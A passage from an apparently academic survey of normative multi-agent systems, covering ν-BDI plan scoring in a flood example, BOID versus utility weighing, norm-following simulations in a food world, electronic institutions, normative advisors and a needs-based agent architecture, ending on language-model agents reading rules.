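A prohibition may apply to a plan only in certain circumstances. A rescue team that must not take people to an unsafe area can still evacuate them somewhere else. An earlier agent language by Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck could suppress plans that would violate a norm, but its norms could refer only to very specific instances of a plan or to every instance. A designer therefore had to write a norm for each unsafe area or forbid evacuation altogether.

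Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, avoid this by attaching constraints to the variables in a norm. Their design is ν-BDI, with the Greek letter nu for "norm" and a pun on "new". Each norm specifies what it requires or forbids, when it takes effect and when it expires. The paper's example is about a flood, and its two norms are:

- It is forbidden to evacuate people to area Y. This takes effect when Y becomes unsafe and ends when Y is safe again.
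- It is obligatory to send emergency services from area Z to area X, where X + 1 ≤ Z ≤ X + 3. This takes effect when X is a high-risk area that everyone has left, and ends when X is secure.

The areas have numbers, so the constraint on Z means that help must come from nearby.

Area 1 is flooding, and areas 2 to 5 are not high-risk. The agent has one plan with three steps: isolate area 1, evacuate its people to area Y, and send emergency services from area Z. The plan requires Y to be lower than Z, which leaves six instances. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the agent's own first step brings the prohibition into force. The agent discovers this by simulating each instance before choosing one. It then adds a point for each norm the instance fulfils and subtracts a point for each it violates:

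| Evacuate to | Send help from | Safe destination? | Help from nearby? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | No | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | No | No | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Yes | No | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends help from area 4. A filter on whole plans might have rejected the evacuation because three of its instances violate the prohibition.

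Suppose area 4 also becomes high-risk and the plan can no longer use it. Three instances of the plan remain, and none complies with both norms. Evacuating to area 2 with help from area 5 violates both, so the agent chooses an instance that violates only one. *Nu-BDI*, an earlier version of the design presented by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2012, already allowed an agent to violate norms selectively and incrementally when it could not achieve its goal otherwise.

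The two instances with one violation have the same score, although one takes people to an unsafe area and the other sends help from too far away. The general formula is like that of Shams and colleagues, with an added reward for fulfilled norms:

Utility = value of the goals achieved + f × w₁ − v × w₂

Here f is the number of norms the plan fulfils, v is the number it violates, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of a fulfilment and a violation. The table sets both weights to 1 and ignores the value of the goals. Because the formula gives every violation the same weight, it cannot treat the safety of the evacuees as more important than the distance the emergency services travel. A designer would need a separate weight for each norm.

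Adding points for fulfilled norms can also let an agent make up for a violation by taking on extra duties and fulfilling them. A plan that triggers two norms and fulfils both scores 2, while a plan that triggers five, fulfils four and violates one scores 3. If the plans' goals are worth the same, the agent prefers the plan with the violation. Setting w₁ to zero removes this incentive.

### Ranking or weighing

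BOID ranks an agent's motives and ν-BDI adds them up. Suppose, in the conference trip example, that the better hotel is worth 40 units to the agent and breaking the budget loses it 30. An agent that weighs the two books the better hotel. If the hotel is worth only 20 units, it books the cheap one. BOID's social agent books the cheap hotel in both cases, because it ranks every obligation above every desire.

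The ranking also doesn't account for how serious a violation is. Exceeding the budget by 5 euros breaks the obligation just as exceeding it by 500 does, unless the designer writes separate rules for small and large amounts. A utility function can vary the penalty with the size of the violation. It can also combine motives, so that a better hotel, a shorter walk and a decent breakfast together outweigh an obligation that none of them would outweigh alone. Combining motives this way seems reasonable for a hotel budget but not for a confidentiality agreement.

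Weighing requires numbers on a common scale, and Conte doubted that people's goals could provide them. A ranking requires only an order, and other agents can use it to predict much of what an agent will do. A colleague who knows that an agent is social can expect it to stay within budget without knowing how much it likes good hotels. This advantage shrinks as the number of rules grows. Meneguzzi and colleagues argue that few practical systems use BOID partly because designers find it hard to see how complex sets of its rules will interact. They also cite the amount of computation it requires and a lack of robust implementations.

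Neither method improves the options it chooses from. In the flood, the best choice depended on having an instance that sent people to area 3 and help from area 4. An agent that considers only plans that violate a norm will select one of them, however carefully it ranks or weighs them.

### Checking where a plan leads

Pardo and Straßer (2024), in *The Goal after Tomorrow*, show that an agent can overlook a good plan because the relevant duty does not exist yet. Their agent wants to meet a friend at a party and has a social obligation to bring snacks to parties. By the time the agent arrives, any shop that sells snacks will be closed.

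At home, the agent's only goal is to meet its friend, because the rule about snacks applies only at a party. Its planner may produce a plan to go straight to the party, which achieves that goal. When the agent arrives, the rule gives it a new goal, but it can no longer buy anything. It has violated the rule even though it could have stopped at a shop on the way. An ordinary BDI agent can make this mistake, and so can one that revises its goals and plans after every action, because the first revision comes when it is already at the party.

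Pardo and Straßer have the agent simulate a plan first to find out which goals it would have afterwards. They write β(s) for the goals an agent has in state s. A plan is a solution if it ends in a state s that satisfies β(s), so that the agent has nothing left to do. Going straight to the party leads to a state where the agent should have snacks and doesn't, so the agent rejects that plan. Buying snacks and then going leads to a state where the agent has met its friend and brought the snacks, so it can carry out that plan.

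How a designer reads a norm also matters. The norm here could mean "if being at a party is a goal, then having snacks is a goal too". An agent whose goal was to be at the party would then want snacks before it left home. This reading does not help here, because the agent's goal is to meet a friend and the party is only a means to that.

Other designs also look ahead, but less far. ν-BDI simulates each instance of a plan, but it does not require an agent to fulfil an obligation in the same state that activates it. The duty to have snacks begins with the last step of the plan, so ν-BDI would record neither a fulfilment nor a violation and would give both plans the same score for norms. It also selects from plans that a designer has written, whereas Pardo and Straßer's agent can itself combine buying snacks and going to the party into a plan.

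They compared six planners for finding such solutions. One searches exhaustively, some plan for the current goal and revise the plan when the simulation reveals a new goal, and another tries to work out a suitable final state before it plans at all. A planner is complete for a problem if some run of it will find a solution when one exists, and the six differ in which problems they are complete for. On a set of benchmark problems, conflicts between short-term and long-term goals forced a trade-off between completeness and plan quality.

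The guarantee depends on the simulation's assumptions that every action has its expected effect, that nothing else changes the world and that the agent can observe everything relevant. An agent that finds the shop sold out faces the same difficulty as before. The test for a solution also applies only to the state in which the plan ends. An agent that drives too fast to the party and then parks would pass, unless the final state records the speeding. Goals in this model depend only on the current state, so the agent also forgets an earlier promise unless the state records it.

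### Where the order comes from

Each design relies on someone to supply its ordering or weights. In BOID, the designer chooses the order of the components. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) classifies agents by how they resolve conflicts, but an agent's type describes the designer's choice and does not justify it. In ν-BDI, the designer sets the value of the goals and the weights of the norms. NoA takes its norms from contracts, and the contracting parties can change them. It can label its plans without a ranking, but an agent with only inconsistent plans needs some further basis for choosing among them.

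Pardo and Straßer assume that the function β lists the goals an agent should have, all things considered. A designer can write this list by hand for each state, or derive it from an ethical theory, a legal theory or a set of norms. If two norms conflict, the logic that produces β has to resolve the conflict before the planner starts. The simulation finds duties that the agent would otherwise have noticed too late, but it does not determine which of two duties is more important.

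Designers often resolve conflicts between norms with rules borrowed from the law. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, list three common ones: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent norm, or the norm from the higher authority. These rules can give different answers. Suppose a company's head office forbids its agents to share customer data, and a department manager later permits them to give delivery addresses to couriers. The permission is more specific and more recent, but the prohibition comes from a higher authority. An agent that uses all three rules also needs to know which one takes priority.

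In *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, Criado, Black and Luck object to deciding such cases by an order fixed in advance and propose looking for the most coherent solution instead. A norm could then prevail in one situation and give way in another. In the delivery address example, the agent might follow the manager's permission when a customer is waiting for a parcel and the head office's prohibition when nobody has ordered anything. The designer would no longer have to rank the two norms, but would have to specify how the agent measures coherence.

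## Did norms make groups of agents work better?

The designs described so far show how one agent might take account of a norm. Researchers ran simulations to find out what happens when a whole group does. Conte and Castelfranchi published the best-known one in 1995, in Gilbert and Conte's collection *Artificial Societies*, and several teams later rebuilt it.

### Fighting over food

Staller and Petta (2001) describe the set-up in *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms*. The world is a grid of 10 by 10 squares with connected edges, so an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. Fifty agents and 25 items of food start in random places. Each agent starts with a strength of 40, gains 20 by eating an item and loses 1 by moving a square. Eating takes two turns, during which a neighbour may attack. An attack reduces the strength of both the attacker and the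 victim by 4, and the attacker gets the food if it is stronger.

Agents prefer free food and consider an attack only if they cannot see or smell any. Conte and Castelfranchi compared three rules for attacking:

- **Blind:** attack any neighbour that is eating.
- **Strategic:** attack only if the eater is no stronger than the attacker.
- **Norm-following:** never attack an agent that is eating its own food. An item belongs to the agent in whose immediate surroundings it appeared, so the norm amounts to "finders keepers".

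All 50 agents in a group used the same rule. Each experiment consisted of 100 runs of 2,000 turns. The norm-followers fought least, became strongest on average and had the least inequality. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, repeated the experiment and obtained these averages:

| Rule | Attacks per run | Average strength | Inequality (standard deviation of strength) |
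|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 9,235 | 4,287 | 1,443 |
| Strategic | 4,634 | 4,727 | 1,775 |
| Norm-following | 3,018 | 5,585 | 604 |

Most of the norm-followers' advantage over the blind agents came from fighting less. They made 6,217 fewer attacks, each of which would have drained a total of 8 units of strength from the two agents involved. This accounts for about 1,000 of the difference of about 1,300 units in average strength. The strategic agents also fought less than the blind ones, but strength was less equally distributed among them, because strong agents could rob weak ones without much risk of being robbed.

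Staller and Petta found the same ranking when they rebuilt the model, and so did Saam and Harrer (1999) in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*. The sizes of the effects varied more between versions. Norm-followers made 1,474 attacks per run in Staller and Petta's version and 1,809 in Saam and Harrer's, where agents acted one after another instead of simultaneously.

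Saam and Harrer also showed that the norm does not always reduce inequality. They let neighbouring agents pool their strength, divide it between two children and die. When the children received equal shares, the norm-followers were still the most equal group. When one child received 90 per cent, the standard deviation of strength was 11,392 among norm-followers and 7,662 among blind agents, although the norm-followers were the strongest on average and fought the least. The norm against robbery protected whatever an agent had, including a large inheritance, while blind attacks spread some of the food around.

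### Norm-followers among cheaters

In these experiments, either every agent in the group obeyed the norm or none did. On an open network, some agents will probably obey while others take advantage of them. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci therefore studied groups in which half the agents followed the norm and the other half, the "cheaters", used the strategic rule.

They also gave some norm-followers a memory. If another agent attacked such a norm-follower while it was eating its own food, the norm-follower recorded the attacker as a cheater and stopped respecting that agent's property. In a further version, norm-followers shared their records with neighbours they did not consider cheaters. The last column of the table is the average of the two halves:

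| What the norm-followers know | Cheaters' strength | Norm-followers' strength | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other agents | 5,897 | 2,634 | 4,266 |
| Which agents have robbed them | 5,973 | 3,764 | 4,869 |
| Also what their neighbours have learned | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,851 |

(The figures in the first row come from Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, which reprints the earlier results.)

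Without any record of cheaters, the mixed group did worse than a group made up entirely of cheaters, whose average strength was 4,727. Here, having half the agents follow a good norm was worse for the group than having no norm. The whole loss fell on the norm-followers, while the cheaters did much better than they would have in the all-cheater group.

Sharing records hardly changed the average for the whole group, but it reduced the gap between the two halves from 2,209 units to 234. Castelfranchi and colleagues therefore describe gossip as a way to redistribute the burden of a norm. Norm-followers did better in crowded worlds than in easier ones, but without exchanging information they never matched the cheaters.

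Hales found a similar pattern when agents acted one at a time in random order. Sharing records reduced the gap from 2,459 to 437, and the group's average stayed at about 4,100. But a norm that only some agents followed did much less damage in this version. The mixed group without records averaged 4,092, compared with 4,134 for a group of cheaters, so the size of the damage may depend on how the program schedules the agents' actions.

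The simulated gossip is also unusually reliable, since agents never lie about one another and a cheater can never clear its name. Saam and Harrer's more basic objection is that the designers never imposed the norm on the cheaters, so a cheater cannot violate it. The norm-followers, however, break their own rule when they take a cheater's food.

Hales then gave reputations to whole groups, so that a single robbery marked every member of the robber's group as a cheater. With the 25 norm-followers in one group and the 25 cheaters in the other, norm-followers who shared information finished ahead, 4,559 to 3,730, because one robbery was enough to warn them about all the cheaters. When Hales swapped one agent from each group, the cheaters finished ahead again, 4,146 to 3,993. Each group now contained a cheater, so both soon had a bad reputation and the norm-followers stopped respecting one another's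 property.

Punishment was not a reliable remedy either. In another of Saam and Harrer's experiments, norm-followers could punish agents they saw robbing someone, which took 4 units from the punisher and 6 from the robber. Norm-followers also lost a small amount to a tax, and punishing robbers increased the value of the food they found. They finished with 2,086 units, slightly more than blind agents but far fewer than strategic agents, which were stealing the larger food items and finished with 6,195. Saam and Harrer consider this model incomplete because the power that agents gain by punishing others never runs out.

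### Agreeing on a convention

The designer chose the norm in all these experiments. Walker and Wooldridge (1995), in *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked whether agents could settle on one without a central authority. They used a larger version of the food world, with 100 agents and 50 items of food on a 15-by-15 grid. The four possible conventions gave precedence to agents on the right, on the left, above or below. Each agent started with a random one and could change it after seeing what others did.

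Walker and Wooldridge tested sixteen rules for changing conventions and repeated each experiment 80 times. After about 300 interactions, the share of agents using the most popular convention ranged from 73 to 99 per cent. Five of the rules show what affected the result:

| When an agent changes its convention | Share using the most popular one | Most changes by any agent |
|---|---|---|
| It has seen another convention more often than its own | 75% | 9 |
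| The same, but it clears its memory after each change | 82% | 20 |
| The same, but it exchanges memories with agents of its own type | 76% | 57 |
| The same, but agents tell others about a convention that is clearly ahead | 99% | 26 |
| As in the previous row, but it must have seen the other convention more than twice as often | 80% | 4 |

When 75 per cent of agents follow the same convention, two agents that meet at random still have a roughly 40 per cent chance of following different conventions. At 99 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent.

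Rapid agreement also had a drawback, because some agents changed their convention many times along the way. Such changes matter little in a simulation but could matter more in practice, and Walker and Wooldridge compare them to an organisation replacing its computer operating system. They thought the last rule in the table was perhaps the best compromise. They could not explain why telling others about a successful convention worked so well, and exchanging memories within a type brought almost no improvement.

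Walker and Wooldridge reported results only on agreement, not on whether agents that agreed on a convention fought less or ate more. They treated the four conventions as equally good, but acknowledged that in practice some conventions are better than others and that a group may settle on a bad one through imitation.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, used a simpler setting, a game in which players benefit from making matching choices. They ran simulations to study how convergence depends on how much memory agents have and how often they update their choices. *The Impact of Locality and Authority on Emergent Conventions* extended this kind of model by letting agents interact only with those nearby and giving some agents authority over others.

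### Learning from a leader and from the group

Boman and Harko Verhagen also gave authority a role. Their agents learn norms from a leader's advice and from the group's feedback on the agents' actions. An agent that learns from feedback may choose badly at first and do better next time, unlike one that follows Boman's decision module.

*Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis, 2008) describes a leader's advice as a way of both spreading and internalising norms. A norm can spread without agents internalising it, so researchers have to measure both what agents believe about the group's norms and how far those norms shape their own choices, though neither measure shows whether the group works better.

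Verhagen developed this approach in a doctoral thesis at Stockholm University, *Norm Autonomous Agents* (2000). The year before, Verhagen and Boman had titled a paper "Norms can replace plans". Traffic laws suggest how that could work, since a robot that can count on others to keep right has less to plan. A test of the idea would need to compare agents that rely on norms with agents that plan, measuring how well each performs and how much computation it uses. The food experiments cannot provide this comparison because their agents never plan more than one move ahead.

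Savarimuthu and colleagues studied a harsher form of group feedback. In their simulation, 100 agents visit a park, and half of them start out as litterers. Some of the others punish litterers they meet, at a small loss to themselves. When a quarter or half of the non-litterers were punishers, everyone eventually stopped littering. When only a tenth were, the punishers' losses built up and everyone ended up littering. Everyone also ended up littering when a quarter were punishers but each punishment brought them a large loss. News about the state of the park could reverse this result, because it led more non-litterers to punish.

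The payoffs in this model show that a norm can spread without benefiting the group. A litterer gains 0.5 units, and each act of littering reduces the group's total payoff by 1 unit. If everyone litters once, each agent ends up with 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. An agent that does not litter loses 0.5 through the extra effort, so each agent also ends up with −0.5 if nobody litters, even before subtracting any losses from punishment.

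### Following a rule and reasoning about one

The food experiments provide fairly good evidence that a shared rule can reduce wasteful conflict, since several reconstructions reproduced the main result. But the result comes from one small world, in which every agent can tell who owns what and nobody disputes it. Hales urges caution in applying the findings to human societies, because the model's assumptions were not checked against any real society.

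The experiments also provide little evidence about the agents that Dignum, Conte and Castelfranchi wanted to build. Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, list the food studies among those in which designers code norms directly into the agents' decision making. A norm-following agent in the 1995 experiment checks who owns the food, without believing that a norm exists, having a reason to accept it or deciding whether to comply. A filter like Boman's could produce the same behaviour.

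Saam and Harrer report that Conte and Castelfranchi distinguished "norm-abiding" agents, whose behaviour matches a norm, from "norm-governed" agents, which have a mental representation of the norm and reason with it. Conte and Castelfranchi expected norm-governed agents to be more useful, but wrote in 1995 that researchers were far from being able to test this. Saam and Harrer classify both the 1998 agents and their own as norm-abiding.

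Staller and Petta came a little closer by building BDI agents that weigh hunger against the norm. An agent's hunger is 8,000 minus its strength, and it considers robbing an owner only if its hunger is at least as great as the weight it gives the norm. At a weight of 8,000, agents always obey. At 7,000, they are willing to rob owners until their own strength exceeds 1,000:

| Weight of the norm | Attacks per run | Average strength | Inequality |
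|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,308 | 4,020 | 1,722 |
| 5,000 | 6,902 | 4,624 | 1,531 |
| 7,000 | 3,289 | 5,408 | 1,413 |
| 8,000 | 1,482 | 5,955 | 418 |

Even a short period of robbery at the start caused a lasting rise in inequality, because some agents got ahead while nobody respected the norm, and the norm then protected their lead.

Strict obedience gave the best results here, but this is weak evidence against letting agents break norms, because the food world contains nothing like an infected file or an ambulance at a red light, where breaking a norm does good. Breaking the norm in the food world only moves food from one agent to another, and both lose strength in the fight. Agents that could recognise a good exception would have had little chance to use that ability. Staller and Petta's agents lacked it anyway, because they considered only their own hunger and the fixed weight of the norm.

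Later experiments gave agents more to reason with, such as EMIL-I-A's estimate of how important a norm is in its group. Campenni, Andrighetto and colleagues compared agents that can recognise norms with simpler agents that copy the majority in *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies*. They used simulations to test whether such agents can find new norms and converge on them when barriers stop beliefs and behaviour from spreading. An agent could do well in this test of norm recognition and still be bad at deciding when to break a norm.

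## Which of the early ideas are used in later agents, including those built on language models?

Later designs mostly kept the idea that an agent should have explicit norms and be able to break them, and some of their designers cite Dignum or Castelfranchi for it. The separate adviser that Boman proposed also reappeared, but probably not through his influence. Agents built on language models can read rules in ordinary language. They run into several problems that the early researchers described, though their developers may not have known the early papers.

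### How the work became a field

Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen organised the first international symposium on normative multi-agent systems at the University of Hertfordshire on 12 and 13 April 2005. It was part of a convention of AISB, the largest AI society in the United Kingdom. The *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005) list fourteen papers, on subjects including emotions, electronic marketplaces and international joint ventures.

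Several researchers from the earlier work took part. Van der Torre had written about diagnosis and decision making in the 1999 journal issue, and Verhagen had worked with Boman on how agents learn a group's norms. Castelfranchi sat on the programme committee. Dignum co-wrote one of the papers, and so did Giovanni Sartor, who had helped introduce the 1999 issue. Boman was not an author or a committee member.

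A year later, in their introduction to a journal issue based on the symposium, Boella and colleagues defined a normative multi-agent system as one that represents its norms explicitly, lets agents decide whether to follow them, and specifies in the norms how far agents may change them. They rejected an earlier definition by Andrew Jones and José Carmo partly because it gave agents no control over the norms.

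Few designs from the 1990s meet all three conditions. A robot under Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws cannot decide to break them. Dignum's agent Al can decide to break its norms, but they are fixed before it starts. Kollingbaum and Norman's laboratory agent comes closer, because it can break a contract or ask the other party to change it.

The definition doesn't specify how an agent reasons about norms, or whether it does. Boella and colleagues treat norms as soft constraints that agents can violate, so the system has to monitor them and respond to violations, which places much of the problem outside the individual agent. Agents can take on roles such as legislator or police officer to do this work.

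According to Boella and colleagues, Paul Davidsson and Stefan Johansson concluded that in an open society, which any agent can join, good conduct depends mainly on the people who own and design the agents. In a more closed society, the people who run the environment can control conduct themselves. Electronic institutions are meant to give them some of that control even when the agents come from strangers.

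### Norms in the surroundings

An electronic institution is a platform that specifies which messages agents may exchange and in what order. It divides a long interaction into scenes, such as an auction and the payment that follows, and gives each agent a role, such as buyer or seller. *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, by García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, added a layer that tracks each agent's obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

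Every outside agent connects to the platform through a governor agent that the platform supplies. The outside agent decides what to offer or accept, and the governor makes sure that its messages follow the protocol. The protocol alone is not enough, because a message can follow it and still be improper. For example, an auction may let agents leave at any time, but a buyer who owes money should not leave.

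The platform therefore keeps a shared record, which contains five kinds of entry about messages. In the paper's example, a seller offers a car for 1,200 at time 10 and the buyer accepts at time 13. (The examples of an attempt and a permission are added here.)

| Entry | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| att | An agent has tried to send the message. | The buyer asks to leave the payment scene. |
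| utt | The platform has accepted the message as legal. | The seller offers the car for 1,200. |
| obl | An agent ought to send the message. | The buyer pays the seller 1,200 at some time after 13. |
| per | An agent may send the message. | The buyer asks for a receipt. |
| prh | An agent must not send the message. | The buyer asks to leave the payment scene. |

The distinction between the first two entries lets outside agents attempt anything without immediately affecting the others. Rules then determine what happens to each attempt. A rule has a condition on the left and changes to the record on the right. In simplified notation, a designer could write the following two rules for a message m:

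att(m) ∧ ¬prh(m) → add utt(m)

att(m) ∧ prh(m) → add fine(sender)

With only the first rule, a forbidden message has no effect, which amounts to regimentation. The second rule also punishes the attempt. If the designer adds utt(m) to the right-hand side of the second rule, the forbidden message goes through, but the sender is still punished. The same platform can therefore block some violations and allow but punish others.

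García-Camino and colleagues also leave the relation between permissions and prohibitions to the designer's rules. A designer who wants an express permission to override a prohibition, as it does in NoA, can write a rule that deletes the prohibition whenever both are in the record. The designer can instead let the prohibition take precedence. This is more flexible than standard deontic logic, but designers can also write rules that make little sense together.

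A major advantage of this approach is that the platform does not depend on how an agent works. The buyer may be a BDI agent, a few lines of code or a person at a keyboard, and does not have to accept the norm or even believe that it exists. If an agent ignores every norm, some of its messages will have no effect.

However, the platform cannot make the buyer pay. It can make nonpayment inconvenient by refusing to let the buyer leave the payment scene, but the buyer's program can stop responding. It also cannot control a sale that the two parties arrange by email, because its guarantees cover only what passes through the governors.

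Dignum contributed to this move with a 2005 symposium paper on norms in electronic institutions, written with Davide Grossi, Huib Aldewereld and Javier Vázquez-Salceda. According to Boella and colleagues, the paper addressed the difficulty that arises when several institutions adopt the same norms but understand the concepts in them differently. For instance, two marketplaces might both forbid the sale of "defective" goods but disagree about whether a worn battery is a defect.

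The governor also resembles Boman's decision module, since both come between an agent's choice and its effect. But Boman's module only advises an agent, which is assumed to follow the advice, while a governor controls the agent's only way to act in the institution. The similarity is too general to be good evidence of influence.

### The adviser returns

Mohajeri Parizi's doctoral thesis from Amsterdam, *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures* (2024), uses a design more like Boman's module. It gives BDI agents "normative advisors", separate programs that track what a set of norms implies. An agent can have several advisors, for example one for the law and one for a contract, and their norms may conflict.

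The norms are written in eFLINT, a programming language based on Hohfeld's legal relations. An eFLINT program describes which actions are possible, who performs them, and which duties they create or end. In the thesis's main example, accepting an offer creates a duty for the buyer to pay and a duty for the seller to deliver. Paying ends the first duty and delivering ends the second.

The buyer in this example wants a book, considers 5 a fair price and has 10 to spend. If a seller asks for 4, the sale goes as follows:

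1. The buyer receives the offer and reports it to its advisor, which records that the buyer now has the power to accept.
2. The buyer checks its own beliefs. It needs the book, 4 is no more than the fair price, and it has enough money, so it sends an acceptance.
3. The seller acknowledges the acceptance. The buyer reports this to the advisor, which works out the two duties and notifies the buyer.
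4. The buyer makes paying a goal, and stores a belief that it should receive the book.
5. The buyer pays and reports the payment, and the advisor ends the duty to pay. When the book arrives, the buyer reports that too.

The advisor is itself a modified BDI agent. It has an eFLINT program that reasons about norms in place of an ordinary agent's store of beliefs. The advisor takes an event from its queue, looks for a plan that fits the current duties and powers, and carries it out. If this changes the duties or powers, the eFLINT program generates new events, which the advisor may pass on to the agent it serves.

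Both Boman and Mohajeri Parizi separate the reasoning about norms from the rest of the agent, but they divide the work differently:

| | Boman's module | Mohajeri Parizi's advisor |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent supplies | Its options, with probabilities and values for their outcomes | Reports of events and actions, or a question about whether an action is permitted |
| What the agent receives | A ranking of the options that violate no norm | Duties and other normative changes, or an answer to its question |
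| When it receives this | After it asks for advice | After it asks, or when a report changes its duties |
| Who weighs gains and losses | The module | The agent |
| Who chooses the norms | The system's designer sets norms for all agents, and users can only add limits | Each agent can adopt or drop sets of norms |
| Violations | The module never suggests one | The agent can ignore a duty |

An agent that drops an advisor is no longer told about that advisor's norms, but other agents may still hold the agent to them. Mohajeri Parizi suggests adding a market authority, with its own advisor, that could warn a buyer that does not pay and eventually ban it from the market.

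Nothing in the thesis indicates that this design came from Boman, who has no entry in its bibliography. Mohajeri Parizi presents the advisor as an alternative to BOID and to the 2002 design by Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, both of which put norms inside the agent's own decision cycle. He also adopts the 2006 definition of a normative multi-agent system. Verhagen, who co-wrote that definition, had worked closely with Boman, but the definition does not mention advisors. The two designs seem most likely to have arisen independently.

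Boman and colleagues separated the norms from the agent because they wanted small agents that could run on the devices in a building. Mohajeri Parizi also wants to take some of the reasoning off the agent, since most norms in a social system do not concern it at any given moment. Another reason for the separation is that norms change and people interpret them differently. If the norms are in a separate program, a designer can replace them without rewriting the agent.

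Like Boman's module, the advisor has the weakness of relying only on what the agent reports. If a buyer pays but doesn't report the payment, the advisor will still treat the debt as open. Two agents with identical norms can therefore disagree about who owes what if they have observed different events.

The system also needs a way to determine what counts as a payment. A seller may receive cash or a notice from a bank, and neither appears in the norms. The designer can have the agent interpret the notice, or add a rule to the eFLINT program under which a completed bank transfer from buyer to seller counts as paying. Philosophers call such a rule a constitutive norm. The early designs mostly dealt with regulative norms, which govern actions that exist with or without the norm, such as driving on the left.

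The thesis offers less guidance on when an agent should break a norm. The buyer pays because its programmer wrote a plan to pay whenever the advisor reports a debt. If the programmer had left that plan out, the buyer would ignore its debts. Mohajeri Parizi calls for a clearer way to express such choices, perhaps as explicit preferences between duties and desires. Castelfranchi and colleagues had left the same decision to the designer in 1999.

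### A restaurant at half capacity

Kammler's doctoral thesis at Umeå in Sweden, *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations* (2025), has a much more direct connection to the early work, since Dignum supervised it. Kammler wanted to help governments test a policy on simulated people before introducing it. He cites Dignum's papers of 1996 and 1999, and credits the 1999 design by Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues with showing that norms matter at several stages of a decision.

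Kammler argues that existing architectures miss two things: people respond only to the parts of a norm that affect them, and they often obey a norm while looking for a way to avoid its effects. When a city lowers a speed limit, a cyclist may not notice. One driver slows down, another leaves home earlier, a third takes a different street and a fourth keeps speeding. A simulation that treats the limit only as a restriction will not show the extra traffic on the other street.

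Kammler believes BOID cannot easily represent this variety because an agent's type settles every conflict in the same way. Kammler also finds the rules for choosing between desires, obligations and norms too vague in the 2002 design that Dignum co-wrote.

Kammler also rejects utility functions, arguing that they give the same action the same value every time. A job that pays 100 dollars is attractive to someone who has 100 dollars in the bank, but much less so to someone who has a million. This is a good objection to a fixed table of values, but a utility function can handle the example, since economists commonly let the value of extra money depend on how much a person already has.

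The alternative in the thesis is a set of needs that work like leaking water tanks. Each need has a current level l and a threshold t, both between 0 and 1. The level falls by a fixed amount at every step unless the agent does something to raise it. The urgency u of the need is:

u = t − l if l is below t, and otherwise u = 0

Suppose a restaurant owner's financial need has a threshold of 0.80 and a level of 0.90. Its urgency is 0, so a new norm that reduces the owner's income doesn't immediately alarm the owner. If the level falls by 0.05 a week and the owner does nothing, the need reaches the threshold after two weeks, and in the third week its urgency is 0.05. The owner may then start to look for a way around the norm. An agent's response can therefore change over time even though its type and the norm stay the same.

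If two actions satisfy the agent's needs equally well, it chooses the one that promotes the value it ranks highest. Its options also depend on its position. For example, a taxi is a workplace for the driver and transport for the passenger. Kammler calls the combination of needs, ranked values and available actions a perspective, and names the whole design the Perspective-Based Agent Deliberation Architecture.

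In a familiar situation, an agent acts from habit, and if another agent's behaviour gets in the way, it looks for an alternative. It reasons about a norm in detail only when the norms have changed in a way that matters to it. This resembles EMIL-I-A, which stops calculating once it has internalised a norm, except that here a threat to the agent's needs makes it deliberate again.

Kammler tested the design with a rule from the COVID-19 pandemic that allowed restaurants to fill only half their seats. The simulation has three restaurants, whose owners make decisions once a week, and guests who choose where to go several times a day. Regular guests expect to get a table anyway, so the rule hardly worries them. Other guests may book ahead or meet their friends in a park. An owner who is losing money can buy cheaper ingredients, but guests with a sensitive palate then enjoy their meals less.

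The experiment ran three scenarios 20 times each. In the first, the half-capacity rule was not in force, so the restaurants could fill all their seats. In the second, the agents could only obey the rule, and in the third they could also work around it or violate it. Kammler compared the results with expected patterns and concluded that they at least partly supported the design. The comparison did not use data from real restaurants, so the experiment is evidence that the agents can respond in plausible ways, but it does not show that a government could rely on the simulation to predict how many owners would break the rule.

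The design stores norms as explicit objects so that modellers can change a rule in one place. In an earlier simulation of the pandemic that Kammler had worked on, each norm was part of the actions it affected, so to change a social-distancing rule, the modellers had to go through every action and adjust its effects. Dignum and colleagues had given a similar reason in 2000 for storing norms as statements, namely that norms become obsolete.

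Kammler argues against a separate advisor, on the grounds that norms cannot be a module on top of an agent's other reasoning. A driver with such a module would stop at every red light, even in an emergency, because the module would not take account of the circumstances. This objection fits a strict filter like Boman's, but it applies less well to Mohajeri Parizi's advisor, which reports a duty and leaves the agent to decide what to do about it. The agent can also consult that advisor at several points in a decision. But the advisor would not detect by itself that a new speed limit makes another street more attractive, so the agent's designer would have to provide for that.

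### When the rules are in ordinary language

None of these agents can read a rule book, so a programmer has to translate each norm into a logical formula, a list of conditions or eFLINT before the agent can use it. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. An agent built on one can work from the rule book itself.

This helps most with interpretation. To write the rule that sellers must disclose known defects, an eFLINT programmer has to specify in advance which conditions count as defects. A language model can usually infer that a buyer would want to know about the laptop's forty-minute battery, even if the rule does not mention batteries. It can also take the purpose of the rule into account, which Dignum's agents could not.

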